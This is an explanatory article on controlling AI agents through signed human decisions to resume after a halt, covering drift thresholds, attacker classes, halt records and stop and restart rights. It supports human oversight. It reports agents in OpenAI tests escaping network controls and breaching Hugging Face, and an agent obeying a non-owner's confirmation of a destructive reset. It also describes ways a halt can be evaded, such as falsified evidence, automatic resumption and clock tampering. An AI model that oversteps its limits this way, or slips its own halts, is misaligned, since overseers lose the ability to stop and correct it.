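# Signed human authorisation for halting and resuming autonomous AI agents

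## Why a halted agent needs a signed human decision

Signed human authorisation is a way to decide what happens to an AI agent after it has stopped. The software around the agent halts it when a fault looks lasting, but has no authority to restart it. A named person reviews what happened, decides whether the agent may resume, and signs the decision with a cryptographic key that neither the agent nor its surrounding software can use. A verifier, the component that checks the signed decision, must accept it before the agent runs again. The decision then goes on file so that someone can establish months later who let the agent continue.

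*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) is the most direct treatment of the subject. It is a single-author preprint, and Fernandez ran the experiments on his own code. He calls the record the procedure leaves an Accountability Proof Block (APB). Its cryptography is standard, as he acknowledges, and two of his four theorems apply known properties of digital signatures to this setting. The proposal is interesting mainly because it addresses who has the authority to restart an agent that stopped for a good reason, and how anyone else would know that this person restarted it.

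### Agents and halts

An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this software by its common name, the harness. The harness connects the model to files, accounts and programs, and determines which actions the agent can take. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define agents by their ability to make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. For example, a hypothetical company might use an agent to pay its invoices. The model reads an invoice, compares it with the purchase order and proposes a payment, and the harness sends the payment instruction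 to the bank.

Halting this agent means the harness stops carrying out the model's proposals. Telling the model to stop is weaker because, as Homeland Security News Wire points out, the instruction achieves little while the agent can still use its tools. Even a proper halt does not undo earlier actions. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece in Gulf News, describes a payment agent that has already passed an instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, and the business has to find out whether the money has gone. Whoever takes over after a halt may therefore have a lot to investigate before considering a restart.

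Signed decisions are for persistent halts, which the system has no authority to clear and which last until an authorised person decides. The system's own recovery procedure is allowed to clear a transient halt, for instance when a worrying measurement returns to normal within a set time.

Stopping agents became a public question in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in internal cyber-security tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

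NIST and two other US agencies gave restarting more attention in the voluntary incident practices they published on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train and evaluate agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices include confirming containment before agents resume work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that organisations should start or resume only when their leadership is satisfied. This advice is sensible, but how could an outsider tell afterwards that the leadership was satisfied, and with what?

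### What a click leaves unproved

The usual answer is an approval step, in which the agent pauses, a message appears, and someone clicks "approve" or types "yes". Suppose the invoice agent has halted, somebody has restarted it, and the log contains `approved: true`.

An auditor who finds that entry a month later cannot tell from it who gave the approval. Several people may share the account, or the agent may work under a person's own login, in which case the log does not distinguish the person from the agent. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes shared and borrowed credentials as common among agents in use, and as hiding both who acted and on what authority.

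The auditor also cannot tell what the person approved. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) observe in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval which names only a run, a tool or a session can be reused for something the approver never saw. Online payments had the same weakness. European rules now tie the code a payer enters to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. An approval for a halted agent must likewise be tied to the particular halt, including its time, its cause and the history that led to it.

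The most serious doubt is whether a person answered at all. When an agent asks for approval in its own chat, anyone or anything able to post there can answer "yes". Kodathala and colleagues retell a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study by Shapira and colleagues, in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner, gave both confirmations. The agent had followed its procedure without establishing that its owner approved.

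The same paper bases its test for approvals on two older lessons. A second login factor, such as a one-time code, helps only if someone who has stolen the password cannot also get the code, and European payment rules tie each code to one particular payment. By the same reasoning, an approval protects an agent's action only if an attacker who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly what then happens. The paper's audit of ten agent runtimes found none that produces an approval record a third party could verify. NIST was still asking for help with the same problem in February 2026. Booth and colleagues listed among their open questions how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when the human approves its actions, and how to trace those actions back to a human authorisation that nobody can later disown, a property called non-repudiation.

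### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, which both papers' designs use, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A record can therefore include a fingerprint of the agent's whole history and stay small. Anyone who later has the full log can hash it and compare the result with the fingerprint in the record. If the company has lost the log, the fingerprint is no help, because nobody can reconstruct the log from it.

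A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, two long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign a message, the owner runs a program that computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. The public key does not help anyone make signatures. In ed25519, the scheme that Fernandez uses, each key is 32 bytes long and each signature is 64 bytes.

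Verifying a signature shows only which key was used to sign. Linking that key to a person depends on a registry that maps each principal (a named person with authority over halts) to a public key and records whether that key is active. If the registry is wrong, a valid signature can be attributed to the wrong person.

A message authentication code, a simpler technique in which both sides hold the same secret, also detects tampering. But anyone who can check such a code can also make one, so a company holding the secret could have written Alice's approval itself. Kodathala and colleagues tested the difference in a formal model of their own approval system, using software that searches for attacks on a protocol. When they replaced the signature with a shared-secret code, four of the five properties they compared still held, including single use of an approval. The fifth, proof to a third party,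 failed, and the company needs that property for a decision that auditors or courts may have to examine.

The remaining tool is canonicalisation, which means writing data in one fixed byte form so that signer and verifier process identical bytes. Without it, all the other tools can fail, because a signature covers bytes and the same facts can be written as different bytes. `{"drift":0.31,"threshold":0.2}` and `{"threshold":0.20, "drift":0.31}` mean the same to a reader, but a signature on the first fails against the second. Both papers use a published standard, RFC 8785, which fixes the order of fields, the format of numbers and the treatment of spaces. Even small departures from the standard can make verification fail. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit formats decimal numbers as Python does, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would hash differently in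 a verifier written in another language. This error is at least a safe one, because it would make the verifier reject a genuine approval rather than accept a false one.

### From the halt to the record

At 10:00:00 the invoice agent halts. Its drift, an estimate of how far its behaviour has moved from an approved baseline, is 0.31 against a threshold of 0.20, and the halt is persistent. The company has three principals, Alice, Bob and Carol. (The case is invented, but the threshold, the three names and the 300-second limit that comes in shortly are all from Fernandez's experiments.)

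The system writes an evidence block that states what happened and when. The block also includes hashes of the baseline and of the agent's history, and an event identifier, which is a random value that identifies this particular halt. The system then notifies a principal, here Alice. Fernandez's formal definitions cover the evidence and the signature but not the notification, so the company has to decide how to reach her and what happens if she is asleep.

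Alice reviews the case. Perhaps the agent has begun to pay invoices that match no purchase order. She can order it to resume, deny the action, or recalibrate, which changes the approved baseline. A decision block records her choice, her identity, her reason and the scope of the permission, for example "resume, invoices under 500 euros only". Her device puts both blocks into canonical form, joins them and signs the result with her private key. Because the signature covers both blocks, nobody can move her "resume" to another halt or change 0.31 to 0.21 afterwards.

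The verifier now checks the signature against the public key that the registry lists for Alice, and checks that she is registered and was active at the time. It also checks that the event identifier is unused and that the record falls inside the freshness window, the longest allowed gap between the record's timestamp and the check. With a window of 300 seconds, a decision that arrives at 10:04:00 passes, but the same decision at 10:06:00 fails. The timestamp belongs to the evidence, so if the system writes the evidence at the moment of the halt, Alice has only five minutes to read the notice, investigate, decide and sign, which is not long given that she may need to ring the bank.

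If every check passes, the system carries out the order. "Resume" lets the agent resume once within the stated scope, and "deny" permanently bars the action. If any check fails, the agent stays halted. The system records the signed APB in an append-only log.

No person took part when Fernandez tested this sequence. In his simulation, 1,800 halts reached the stage of a signed decision, and a rule in the code made each decision from the drift value alone. With the default settings, the result was "resume" all 1,800 times. With lower cut-offs, there were 1,037 resumptions, 727 denials and 36 recalibrations. The invoice agent's drift of 0.31 would have led to a "resume" under the default settings and a "deny" under the lower ones, and either record would have passed verification as a decision by the simulation's one registered principal, also named Alice. A valid signature can therefore exist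 without anyone having thought about the case. The experiment is a fair test of the mechanism, but it doesn't test whether people decide well or in time.

### Five kinds of attacker

Fernandez sorts attackers into five classes. One is an outsider with no access to the system, who wants to forge a decision in Alice's name but cannot do so without her private key.

A compromised system process is more worrying, since it runs inside the software that halted the agent and can read and write anything there. It also lacks the private key, so it cannot forge Alice's signature. Fernandez's theorem rules out that forgery, but it doesn't rule out two other attacks. Because the system writes the evidence, a compromised process could report a drift of 0.21 and a harmless cause, and Alice would put a valid signature on a false account. It might also restart the payments without any record, if it can reach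 the payment credentials.

A replay attacker resubmits a genuine decision, for example to try to lift Thursday's halt with Tuesday's "resume". The freshness window and the event identifier are meant to prevent this. An interceptor changes a decision on its way from Alice to the verifier, for example from "deny" to "resume", but the signature then no longer matches.

Fernandez tried nine kinds of tampering, forgery and replay on each of 200 freshly signed records, and his verifier rejected all 1,800 attempts. This is decent evidence that the code has no crude bug, but of little more, because any correct implementation of ed25519 should reject a signature made of random bytes.

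The fifth attacker is the compromised principal, someone who has obtained the private key of Alice, Bob or Carol. Fernandez says the APB does not protect against this attacker. Kodathala and colleagues likewise say their system does not protect against a compromised phone or a person who knowingly approves a harmful action shown accurately on the screen.

### Accountability and access control

Access control determines in advance who may do what and blocks everything else, while accountability establishes afterwards who did what. Fernandez classes the APB as an accountability mechanism and says explicitly that it is not an access-control mechanism. His verifier does provide some access control, since it rejects decisions from employees who are not in the registry. But the scope of a decision is free text in his implementation, and the verifier does not check whether Alice's job entitles her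 to grant what she has written there. If she is bribed or tired and signs "resume, no payment limit", the record still verifies and the money leaves, though the company has proof of whose key authorised it.

Such proof is useful, for instance, in a dismissal or a lawsuit. It may also make principals more careful, though neither paper has data on real approvers.

Fernandez's claim that a principal cannot deny a signed decision is too strong. The signature shows only that Alice's key signed certain bytes. If a thief had the key, Alice can truthfully deny the decision. Kodathala and colleagues are more careful. They say that anyone with the public key can verify that the user's device signed a particular request, but that concluding the user saw the request and agreed to it requires further assumptions, including that the page showed the same request the device signed.

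A company that wants to prevent a bad restart, rather than only attribute it, must add a safeguard beyond the APB. One option that Fernandez describes is threshold approval, which requires at least *k* of *n* registered principals to sign the same decision. If the company required two signatures out of three, a thief with Alice's key would still need Bob's or Carol's.

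## When a halt becomes persistent and what can end it

Alice has to sign only for halts that the system has no authority to clear, so how often it calls her depends on how it classifies halts. The agent may restart without her if the system classifies a lasting fault as transient, but she will get many unnecessary calls if it treats every brief disturbance as persistent.

### The two design rules

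Fernandez takes two rules from an earlier paper in his series. The first bars the system from changing its own admission baseline, the approved reference state against which it measures the agent's behaviour. Otherwise the system could end any drift halt by adopting the agent's current behaviour as the new reference. The rule also covers the registry of principals, which only a signed decision to recalibrate can change.

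The second rule separates persistent halts from transient ones. It uses the drift score D̂, a threshold θ and a period ΔT called the persistence window. A halt that begins at time t₀ is persistent if

D̂(t) ≥ θ for every t from t₀ to t₀ + ΔT.

If the score drops below θ before the window ends, the halt is transient.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, explains how to calculate the score. During the agent's first 50 steps, the system records how often the agent uses each tool and how deeply it delegates tasks to other agents. These figures then stay frozen as the baseline, and the later score has three parts:

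D̂ = 0.40 × change in tool use + 0.35 × average risk of the tools used + 0.25 × change in delegation depth.

The change in tool use is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. Someone assigns each tool a risk between 0 and 1 in advance. The system also smooths the score by adding 15% of the latest reading to 85% of the previous value.

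The same paper has some evidence for freezing the baseline. In a simulation of an agent that gradually changed its tools, the score from a detector that used the agent's recent history as its reference peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 because the reference had absorbed the drift. The score with a frozen baseline kept rising, but had reached only 0.217 by then. The simulation therefore shows that a moving reference loses sensitivity, but not that a frozen one gives a stronger signal.

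The second rule does not specify what to measure during a halt, so a company that adopts it has to decide. The score depends on the agent's actions, and a halted agent takes none. Unless the system keeps scoring the actions that the model proposes and the harness blocks, the score will not change and every drift halt will last the whole window.

### The recovery loop

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) describes the procedure that can clear a halt without a person. Before each action, the system checks whether it has the facts needed to decide if the action is permissible. In the paper's example, these are the status of an account, a transaction limit and a risk indicator. If the system has all three and they are in order, the transaction goes ahead. If the amount exceeds the limit, the system refuses the transaction. If the uncertainty about the risk indicator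 is 0.35 and the maximum allowed is 0.20, the system cannot determine whether the transaction is permissible, so it halts.

The recovery loop has five stages. The system works out which facts are missing, and its drift monitor directs the search towards them. It gathers more information or narrows the action, and it can go back to its last consistent state. It then repeats the check, and either leaves the halt, stays halted or escalates the case. If the invoice agent halted because the bank's risk service was down for a minute, the loop could clear the halt as soon as the service came back.

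Fernandez proves that the loop eventually leaves the halt under three assumptions: every missing fact becomes available in finite time, the checks finish, and the facts stay stable long enough to complete a check. The proof adds little to the assumptions, but an operator can use them to see what has to go right. He concedes that if some facts never become available, the system may stay halted indefinitely.

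The loop doesn't fit the second design rule very well, because the loop ends when the missing facts arrive and the rule depends only on drift. A failure of the risk service could halt an agent whose drift is 0.05, and that halt would be neither transient nor persistent, because the drift score never reached the threshold. The facts might also return while drift is still high. A separate check tests for drift just before the action, but the system can continue if the drift doesn't affect any fact the decision depends on.

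In the published pseudocode, the loop repeats without limit, but the completeness proof below assumes a fixed maximum number of attempts. The company has to choose that maximum, because without one, a halt that the loop cannot clear might never reach Alice.

### Resume, deny or recalibrate

A "resume" permits only one restart, so Alice has to decide again if the agent halts again. A "deny" bars one action but doesn't settle whether the agent may continue its other work. If Alice denies a payment to an unknown supplier, for example, it is unclear whether the agent may process the other forty invoices. None of the three outcomes permanently shuts down the agent. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, gives the operator separate controls to pause, resume and stop each agent. A company using Fernandez's scheme would do well to add a similar distinction between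 refusing an action and shutting down the agent.

His papers also use "deny" in two senses. In the recovery loop, it is an automatic finding that an action is not permissible. In the completeness proof, he describes it as a human decision to refuse, even though the loop can produce it before anyone has seen the case. The log should use a different word for each sense so that an auditor can tell them apart.

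"Recalibrate" needs the most care because it changes what will count as drift from then on. It is the right choice if the company has given the agent a new kind of invoice and the old baseline no longer fits. But if the agent has developed a fault, recalibrating to its present behaviour makes the fault part of the baseline. The automatic policy in Fernandez's code selects "recalibrate" for the highest drift scores. With the lower cut-offs from his simulation, a score of 0.31 leads to a denial and a score of 0.33 to a recalibration. This seems backwards to me, because the largest departures from approved behaviour deserve the most suspicion.

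Recalibration cannot stop every alarm, though, because the risk part of the score is an absolute average that does not depend on the baseline. With the weights above, an agent whose tools have an average risk of more than about 0.57 will exceed a threshold of 0.20 even after recalibration.

### What the completeness theorem covers

Fernandez's main theorem is that every halt ends in exactly one of two ways. Either it is transient and the recovery loop resumes the agent within its permitted attempts, or it is persistent and a principal signs a valid APB.

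The proof covers both kinds of halt. For a transient halt, the recovery loop runs, and if it fails, the halt then counts as persistent. The first design rule prevents the system from ending a persistent halt by changing the baseline, so only a principal's decision can end it. The system can build the evidence in finite time, and a principal with a valid key can sign it.

The last step can fail because a principal who can sign may not do so. A separate theorem on termination covers only the system's part. The evidence block always has six fields, and the slowest to produce are the hashes of the baseline and the agent's history, so the time needed grows at most in proportion to the combined size of the baseline and history. There is no limit on how long a person can take to read the notice, investigate and decide. If Alice is on holiday and nobody else responds, the halt stays open indefinitely.

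Read literally, the completeness theorem is then false, because the halt has not ended in either way. The proof supports the weaker claim that if a halt ends, it ends in one of these two ways. Fernandez limits the theorem's scope to exclude infrastructure failures, compromised principals and events outside the protocol, such as a registry that has stopped working or a signing device that nobody can reach. The exclusions should also cover a principal who doesn't answer.

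The weaker claim is still a useful requirement for engineers. It rules out a timer that restarts the agent after an hour, an administrator's restart button that bypasses the verifier, and a deployment script that relaunches everything. Engineers can search the code for such routes and remove them. The company can still put a time limit on Alice's response, provided that the agent stays stopped and the case passes to another principal when the limit expires.

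Staying stopped can also cause harm. Suppliers go unpaid while the invoice agent waits, and an agent that controls industrial cooling could do serious damage by stopping. Where stopping is unsafe, the operator needs a fallback, such as a simple controller or a person who takes over the work. In the recovery-loop paper, Fernandez maintains that in safety-critical systems halting is always preferable to acting without established authority, but this holds only where stopping is safe.

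### The test with 3,812 halts

To test completeness, Fernandez ran his software with a scripted stand-in for a language model. He made ten runs of 1,000 steps, each with 50 steps to establish the baseline and 950 in which the agent's behaviour drifted. The runs produced 3,812 halts. The recovery loop cleared 2,012 of them, about 53%, and the remaining 1,800 all ended with a signed record. The share cleared by recovery ranged from 45% to 66% across runs.

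The count of zero unresolved halts is weaker evidence than it looks, because only a software fault could have left a halt unresolved. The automated policy that stood in for the principal always gave an answer. The experiment shows that the parts of the program work together, but it did not test what happens when the principal is late, absent or undecided. A human in Alice's role could not have kept up, since the program needed a signature every five or six steps on average.

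The program also did not use the persistence window to sort halts. It classified a halt as one for a principal to handle when the recovery loop failed, regardless of the drift score over any period. The experiment therefore did not test the second design rule.

When Fernandez repeated the ten runs with the lower cut-offs, many decisions changed from "resume" to "deny" or "recalibrate", but the totals for halts, recoveries and signed records stayed exactly the same. If the denials had permanently barred actions, or the recalibrations had changed the baseline, some later steps should have gone differently. Most likely, the simulation recorded the decisions without carrying them out. Fernandez takes the identical totals as evidence that completeness does not depend on the policy, but they could only show this if the decisions had affected the agent.

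### How soon the models drifted

To set the persistence window, a company needs to know how drift develops. Fernandez measured T*, the first step at which an agent's drift score exceeds the threshold, in six small open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. He ran each model three times for 500 steps after a 50-step baseline, with the threshold at 0.20. Five models crossed the threshold, at mean steps between 151 and 264. The largest, gpt-oss:20b, did not cross it and ended with a score of 0.071. Fernandez suggests that this model may resist this kind of drift, might have crossed the threshold later, or may strongly prefer low-risk tools under this prompt.

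These numbers are weak evidence about agents doing ordinary work. The models' instructions included an escalation protocol, and Fernandez conjectures that this protocol determines T*. His earlier simulations in *From Admission to Invariants* give some support to this conjecture. He ran the same gradual change of tools over 300 steps and again over 1,000. The score crossed the threshold at step 256 in the short run and at step 794 in the long one, in each case about four-fifths of the way from the start of the drift to the end of the run. T* depended heavily on the pace of the script. The invoice agent has no such script, and it might drift suddenly after a software update or never drift at all.

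In a second experiment, Fernandez ran three of the models at four sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choices are. He counted T* as stable if a model's averages stayed within 10 steps of each other. The averages varied by 2 steps for llama3.2 and 5 for mistral, but for gemma4 they ranged from 239 to 290, with the highest at the highest temperature. Fernandez calls these results exploratory because he ran each combination of model and temperature only three times, and he says a proper test would need at least ten runs per combination.

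### Setting the persistence window

Fernandez turns these measurements into a rule for choosing the window:

3σ ≤ ΔT ≤ T*/2,

where σ is the standard deviation of T* from run to run. For llama3.2, with a T* of 151 and a σ of 0.9, the window can be anywhere from 2.7 to 75.5 steps. For gemma4 at temperature 0.8, with a T* of 290 and a σ of 18.4, it must be between 55.2 and 145 steps. A window of 30 steps would therefore suit the first model and be too short for the second. The table shows both experiments at temperature 0.4, with the window calculated from the first.

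| Model | T* in the six-model study | T* in the temperature study | Permitted window, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2:3b | 151 ± 0.9 | 155 ± 1.6 | 2.7 to 75.5 |
| qwen2.5:7b | 154 ± 2.9 | not tested | 8.7 to 77 |
| mistral:7b | 157 ± 0.0 | 157 ± 2.2 | 0 to 78.5 |
| deepseek-r1:8b | 160 ± 0.8 | not tested | 2.4 to 80 |
| gemma4 | 264 ± 5.2 | 255 ± 7.3 | 15.6 to 132 |
| gpt-oss:20b | not reached | not tested | undefined |

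The values of σ are not reliable enough to set the lower limit. For llama3.2 at the same temperature, one experiment gave a T* of 151 and the other 155. This four-step difference is more than four times the σ of 0.9 used for the lower limit. For mistral, all three runs in the first study gave the same T*, so σ was zero and the rule would permit a window of zero length. With the σ from the second study, the lower limit would be 6.6 steps.

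More runs would fix this, but not the reasoning behind the two limits. Fernandez says the upper limit ensures that a halt is declared before drift reaches the threshold. This cannot happen under his second rule, because the window opens only once the score is at or above the threshold. The limit only caps the delay after the score crosses it. If llama3.2 crosses at step 151 and the window is 75.5 steps long, the halt becomes persistent after step 226 at the earliest.

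The lower limit is meant to prevent false alarms, which depend on how long the score stays high for a harmless reason, but σ measures how much the moment of crossing varies between runs. Suppose the invoice agent's score is 0.31 and its behaviour immediately returns to normal, with new readings of 0.10. Because of the smoothing, the score needs five more steps to fall below 0.20. With a window of 2.7 steps, the halt would already count as persistent by then, and Alice would get a call about an agent that had recovered.

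A better method would be to run the agent on ordinary work, record how long its harmless excursions above the threshold last, and make the window longer than nearly all of them. The company could set the upper limit by how long it is willing to wait before telling someone. As long as the agent really is stopped, a longer window delays its work but doesn't allow further damage.

### Keeping a halt in force after a restart

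None of this helps if the halt disappears when the software restarts. Agents commonly run in containers, packaged environments that a hosting platform routinely stops and replaces. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. Of the 58 that pause for human input, 56 could be assessed, and 23 of those lose the paused run when they restart. Among the 265 systems that need to keep information from one request to the next, 99 lose it in a restart and 110 lose it when the platform replaces the container. Of the 99, 77 have no permanent storage and 22 have some but do not save the agent's state there.

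These figures come from reading code and configuration files. Mastouri and colleagues also ran 12 of the systems and triggered the restarts, crashes and replacements. Of 16 failures they had predicted from the files, 14 occurred.

If a restart loses a paused run, the agent may sit idle. Alice's case has then vanished, but no harm follows. The greater danger is that the agent escapes the halt and goes back to work. On both tested systems that use LangGraph's production server, the server resumed interrupted runs by itself and completed them between 10 and 221 seconds later. Users want this after an ordinary crash, but for an agent under a persistent halt it would be an unauthorised restart, unless the server first checked whether a halt was open. The server also repeats the interrupted step, which can send the same payment twice.

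The system should therefore keep a record of each open halt outside the agent's own saved state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring an older checkpoint (a saved copy of an agent's state) does not change the outside world, so the two may no longer match. If the 10:00 halt were recorded only in the agent's checkpoints, restoring the one from 09:55 would bring back an agent with no halt. *StateM* (2026) describes a separate control record for each run, containing the current state, past transitions and check results, which the agent can consult after a restart. A halt record could work similarly, but the harness should read it before the agent starts, and the agent must not be able to change it.

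The system has to write this record at the moment of the halt, because it may be killed soon afterwards. By default, Docker, a common container platform, kills a program 10 seconds after telling it to stop if it is still running. All eight production-server deployments that Mastouri and colleagues could assess kept this default, although the server allows up to 180 seconds for running work to finish. The append-only log in Fernandez's implementation cannot replace this record, because it stores signed decisions, and a halt still waiting for Alice's decision has none.

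When the harness starts, it reads the record and keeps the agent stopped if a halt is open. It should also keep the agent stopped if the record is missing or unreadable, since the lost record may have contained a halt. A new agent therefore needs an explicit entry permitting its first start; otherwise, deleting the file would free a halted agent. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, recommend a similar default for recovery in general, under which the system must find a supported starting point and a permitted action or withhold automatic continuation. In their tests, a system could restore its files accurately and complete its task even when it had resumed from a point the rules did not allow, so a restart that appears to work is not evidence that anyone authorised it.

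Under this default, healthy agents that restart during a storage failure will stay down. For the invoice agent, a few hours' delay is probably less harmful than letting a faulty agent make payments. A company with more urgent work could keep a second copy of the record.

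## Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

So far, the software has started every halt. But a clerk who notices the invoice agent paying strange suppliers may want to stop it before its drift score reaches the threshold, and Fernandez defines no order for this. His principals can only answer a halt, with "resume", "deny" or "recalibrate". The company therefore has to decide who may stop the agent, and it should not simply reuse the list of people who may restart it.

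### Why a restart needs more evidence than a stop

Suppose a day's stoppage costs the company €500 in late fees, while a day of faulty payments costs €50,000. If p is the probability that the agent is faulty, leaving it running for a day has an expected cost of p × €50,000, so stopping it is cheaper whenever p is above 500/50,000, or 1%. A clerk who thinks there is a 5% chance of a fault is therefore right to stop the agent, even though 19 out of 20 such stops will be unnecessary.

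By the same figures, Alice should restart the agent only when she is at least 99% sure that it is sound. Although the threshold is the same, meeting it takes much more work. Two odd lines on a screen can justify the clerk's 5%, but Alice may need the bank's records and the agent's full history to reach 99%. This is the main reason to let many people stop an agent but only a few restart it.

The errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the harness wrongly refuses the clerk's order, the agent goes on sending money. If someone wrongly restarts the agent, the losses begin again, perhaps after everyone has stopped watching. A false stop mainly makes the agent unavailable, and the company can recover by paying its suppliers a day late.

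This argument is weaker where stopping an agent causes serious losses, and it may even reverse for an agent that controls industrial cooling. It also needs care when applied to an agent that watches the company's network for intruders, because an intruder would want to stop that agent first.

### Three rules for stop orders

The most permissive rule lets anyone stop the agent, as anyone may press the red button beside an escalator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with stopping machines and AI systems, uses the escalator to illustrate two opposite failures. The first is that nobody presses the button when they should. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later.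 The second is that someone presses the button without cause, which can injure riders.

The first failure suggests that permission is not enough, because when everyone can stop an agent, nobody may be responsible for doing it. The company should let any employee stop the invoice agent and also make a particular person on each shift responsible for doing so. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports similar advice in earlier guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which told organisations to settle before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. That list should also include who can restart it.

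A stricter rule lets only a principal stop the agent, and any one of them can do so after an ordinary login. This prevents pranksters and strangers from stopping it, but also the clerk, who has to find Alice, Bob or Carol while the payments continue.

Under the strictest rule, the harness obeys only signed stop orders. The company then knows whose key stopped the agent, but a stop order can fail for the same reasons as a signed "resume". Alice's phone may be flat, the registry may be down, or two programs may write the same number differently, so that the signature check fails. Such a failure is safe for an approval, but a failed stop order leaves the agent running. An automatic monitor would also need its own key, or the harness would reject its stop orders.

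For most agents, the company should carry out a stop order before questioning it. The harness halts the agent on any employee's order, logs the account that sent it, and requires a principal's signature only for the restart. A signature on a stop order is useful as a record, but the stop shouldn't depend on it.

This rule makes st orders easy to forge. A forged stop is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable without gaining control of it, and the usual defences apply. The company can restrict stop orders to those sent from inside its own network, and a principal can withdraw the right to stop from an account that abuses it. The harness should not limit how often it obeys stop orders overall, because an attacker could use up the limit with false alarms before a real one. It also should not offer a quick unsigned restart for stops that look false, because an attacker would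 target it.

### Leases

Under all three rules, the agent keeps running until it receives an order to halt. Under a lease, the agent may instead act only while it has a signed permission with an expiry time, and it halts unless someone renews the permission. The table compares the four arrangements, excluding halts that the software triggers by itself.

| Arrangement | The network fails | No principal is available | An attacker interferes |
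|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may stop | Remote orders do not arrive, and the agent keeps running | Other people can still stop it | Can halt the agent at will |
| Any one principal may stop | As above | The agent keeps running | Needs a principal's login to halt it |
| Only signed orders count | As above | The agent keeps running | Needs a principal's key to halt it |
| Lease | The agent halts when the lease expires | The agent halts when the lease expires | Can halt it by blocking renewals, but needs a key to keep it running |

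The length of the lease limits the damage when no stop order gets through. If the invoice agent makes one payment a minute and has a 60-minute lease, it can make up to 60 more payments after contact is lost. A one-minute lease would cut this to one payment, but no person can sign a renewal every minute. A program would have to sign instead, and the renewals would then show only that the program was working.

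A compromise is to use two kinds of lease. Alice signs one lease for the working day, and a program issues one-minute leases within it as long as its checks pass and no halt is open. The second condition is needed because the program could otherwise restart an agent that is waiting for Alice's decision.

A lease also depends on a clock and on something that enforces the expiry. If the agent can change the clock, it can extend its own permission. Putting the expiry into the credentials is safer. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC recommends giving agents credentials with the shortest viable lifetime. If the bank issues the invoice agent an access token that lasts ten minutes, the bank refuses payments after that, whatever the agent or its harness does.

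However, an ordinary outage of the renewal service stops every healthy agent that depends on it. This is a nuisance for agents that handle invoices. If an agent controls industrial cooling, the fallback controller has to take over when the lease runs out, and engineers should test the handover in advance.

### Restarts in factories and finance

Other fields separated stopping from restarting long before AI agents existed. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, a stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets the device that triggered it. The reset must not restart the machine, only permit a restart by a separate command.

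In the sequence described earlier, the agent restarts as soon as the verifier accepts Alice's "resume". If this were split into two steps, Alice could clear the halt while someone checks that the payment queue is in order, and a second person could then start the agent. The extra step takes little effort and gives the company a last chance to notice any other unresolved problem.

Under the US workplace rule 29 CFR 1910.147, a worker maintaining a machine fits a lock that keeps the power off, and the same worker must remove it. When several people work on a machine, each fits a personal lock, and the machine cannot start until the last one is off. Agents could use the same arrangement. If Alice halts the invoice agent over strange payments and the security team halts it over a leaked password, each halt should need its own decision to resume.

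The rule has an exception for an absent worker. The employer may direct someone else to remove the lock, under a documented procedure that is as safe as removal by the worker. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know the lock is gone before they start work there again.

The analogy is limited because the lock protects the person who fitted it, and that person knows when they are clear of the machine. The clerk who stopped the invoice agent isn't in danger and may not know whether the fault is gone, so he should not have to approve the restart. But Alice should ask him what he saw, and somebody should tell him when the agent is running again so that he can watch for the same sign.

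Compound, a lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, gives the powers to pause and unpause to different parties. In version 2, an account called the pause guardian can pause new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations. The code lets only the administrator unpause them, and holders of Compound's token control that role by voting. Someone who steals the guardian's key can therefore interrupt the service but cannot restart a function that the guardian paused for good reason.

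The guardian also cannot prevent customers from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. This limits the harm from a false stop and is worth copying. A stop on the invoice agent should block new payments but still let people cancel old ones. Compound's restart is slow, however, because a vote takes days. A company that wants its suppliers paid this week needs a smaller group that can restart the agent.

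### Keeping the launcher from restarting alone

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. The person who launched an agent should not be the only one able to restart it after a halt. That person may have a deadline or have written the instruction that caused the fault. If the agent uses that person's login, anyone who has taken over the agent may also be able to act as that person.

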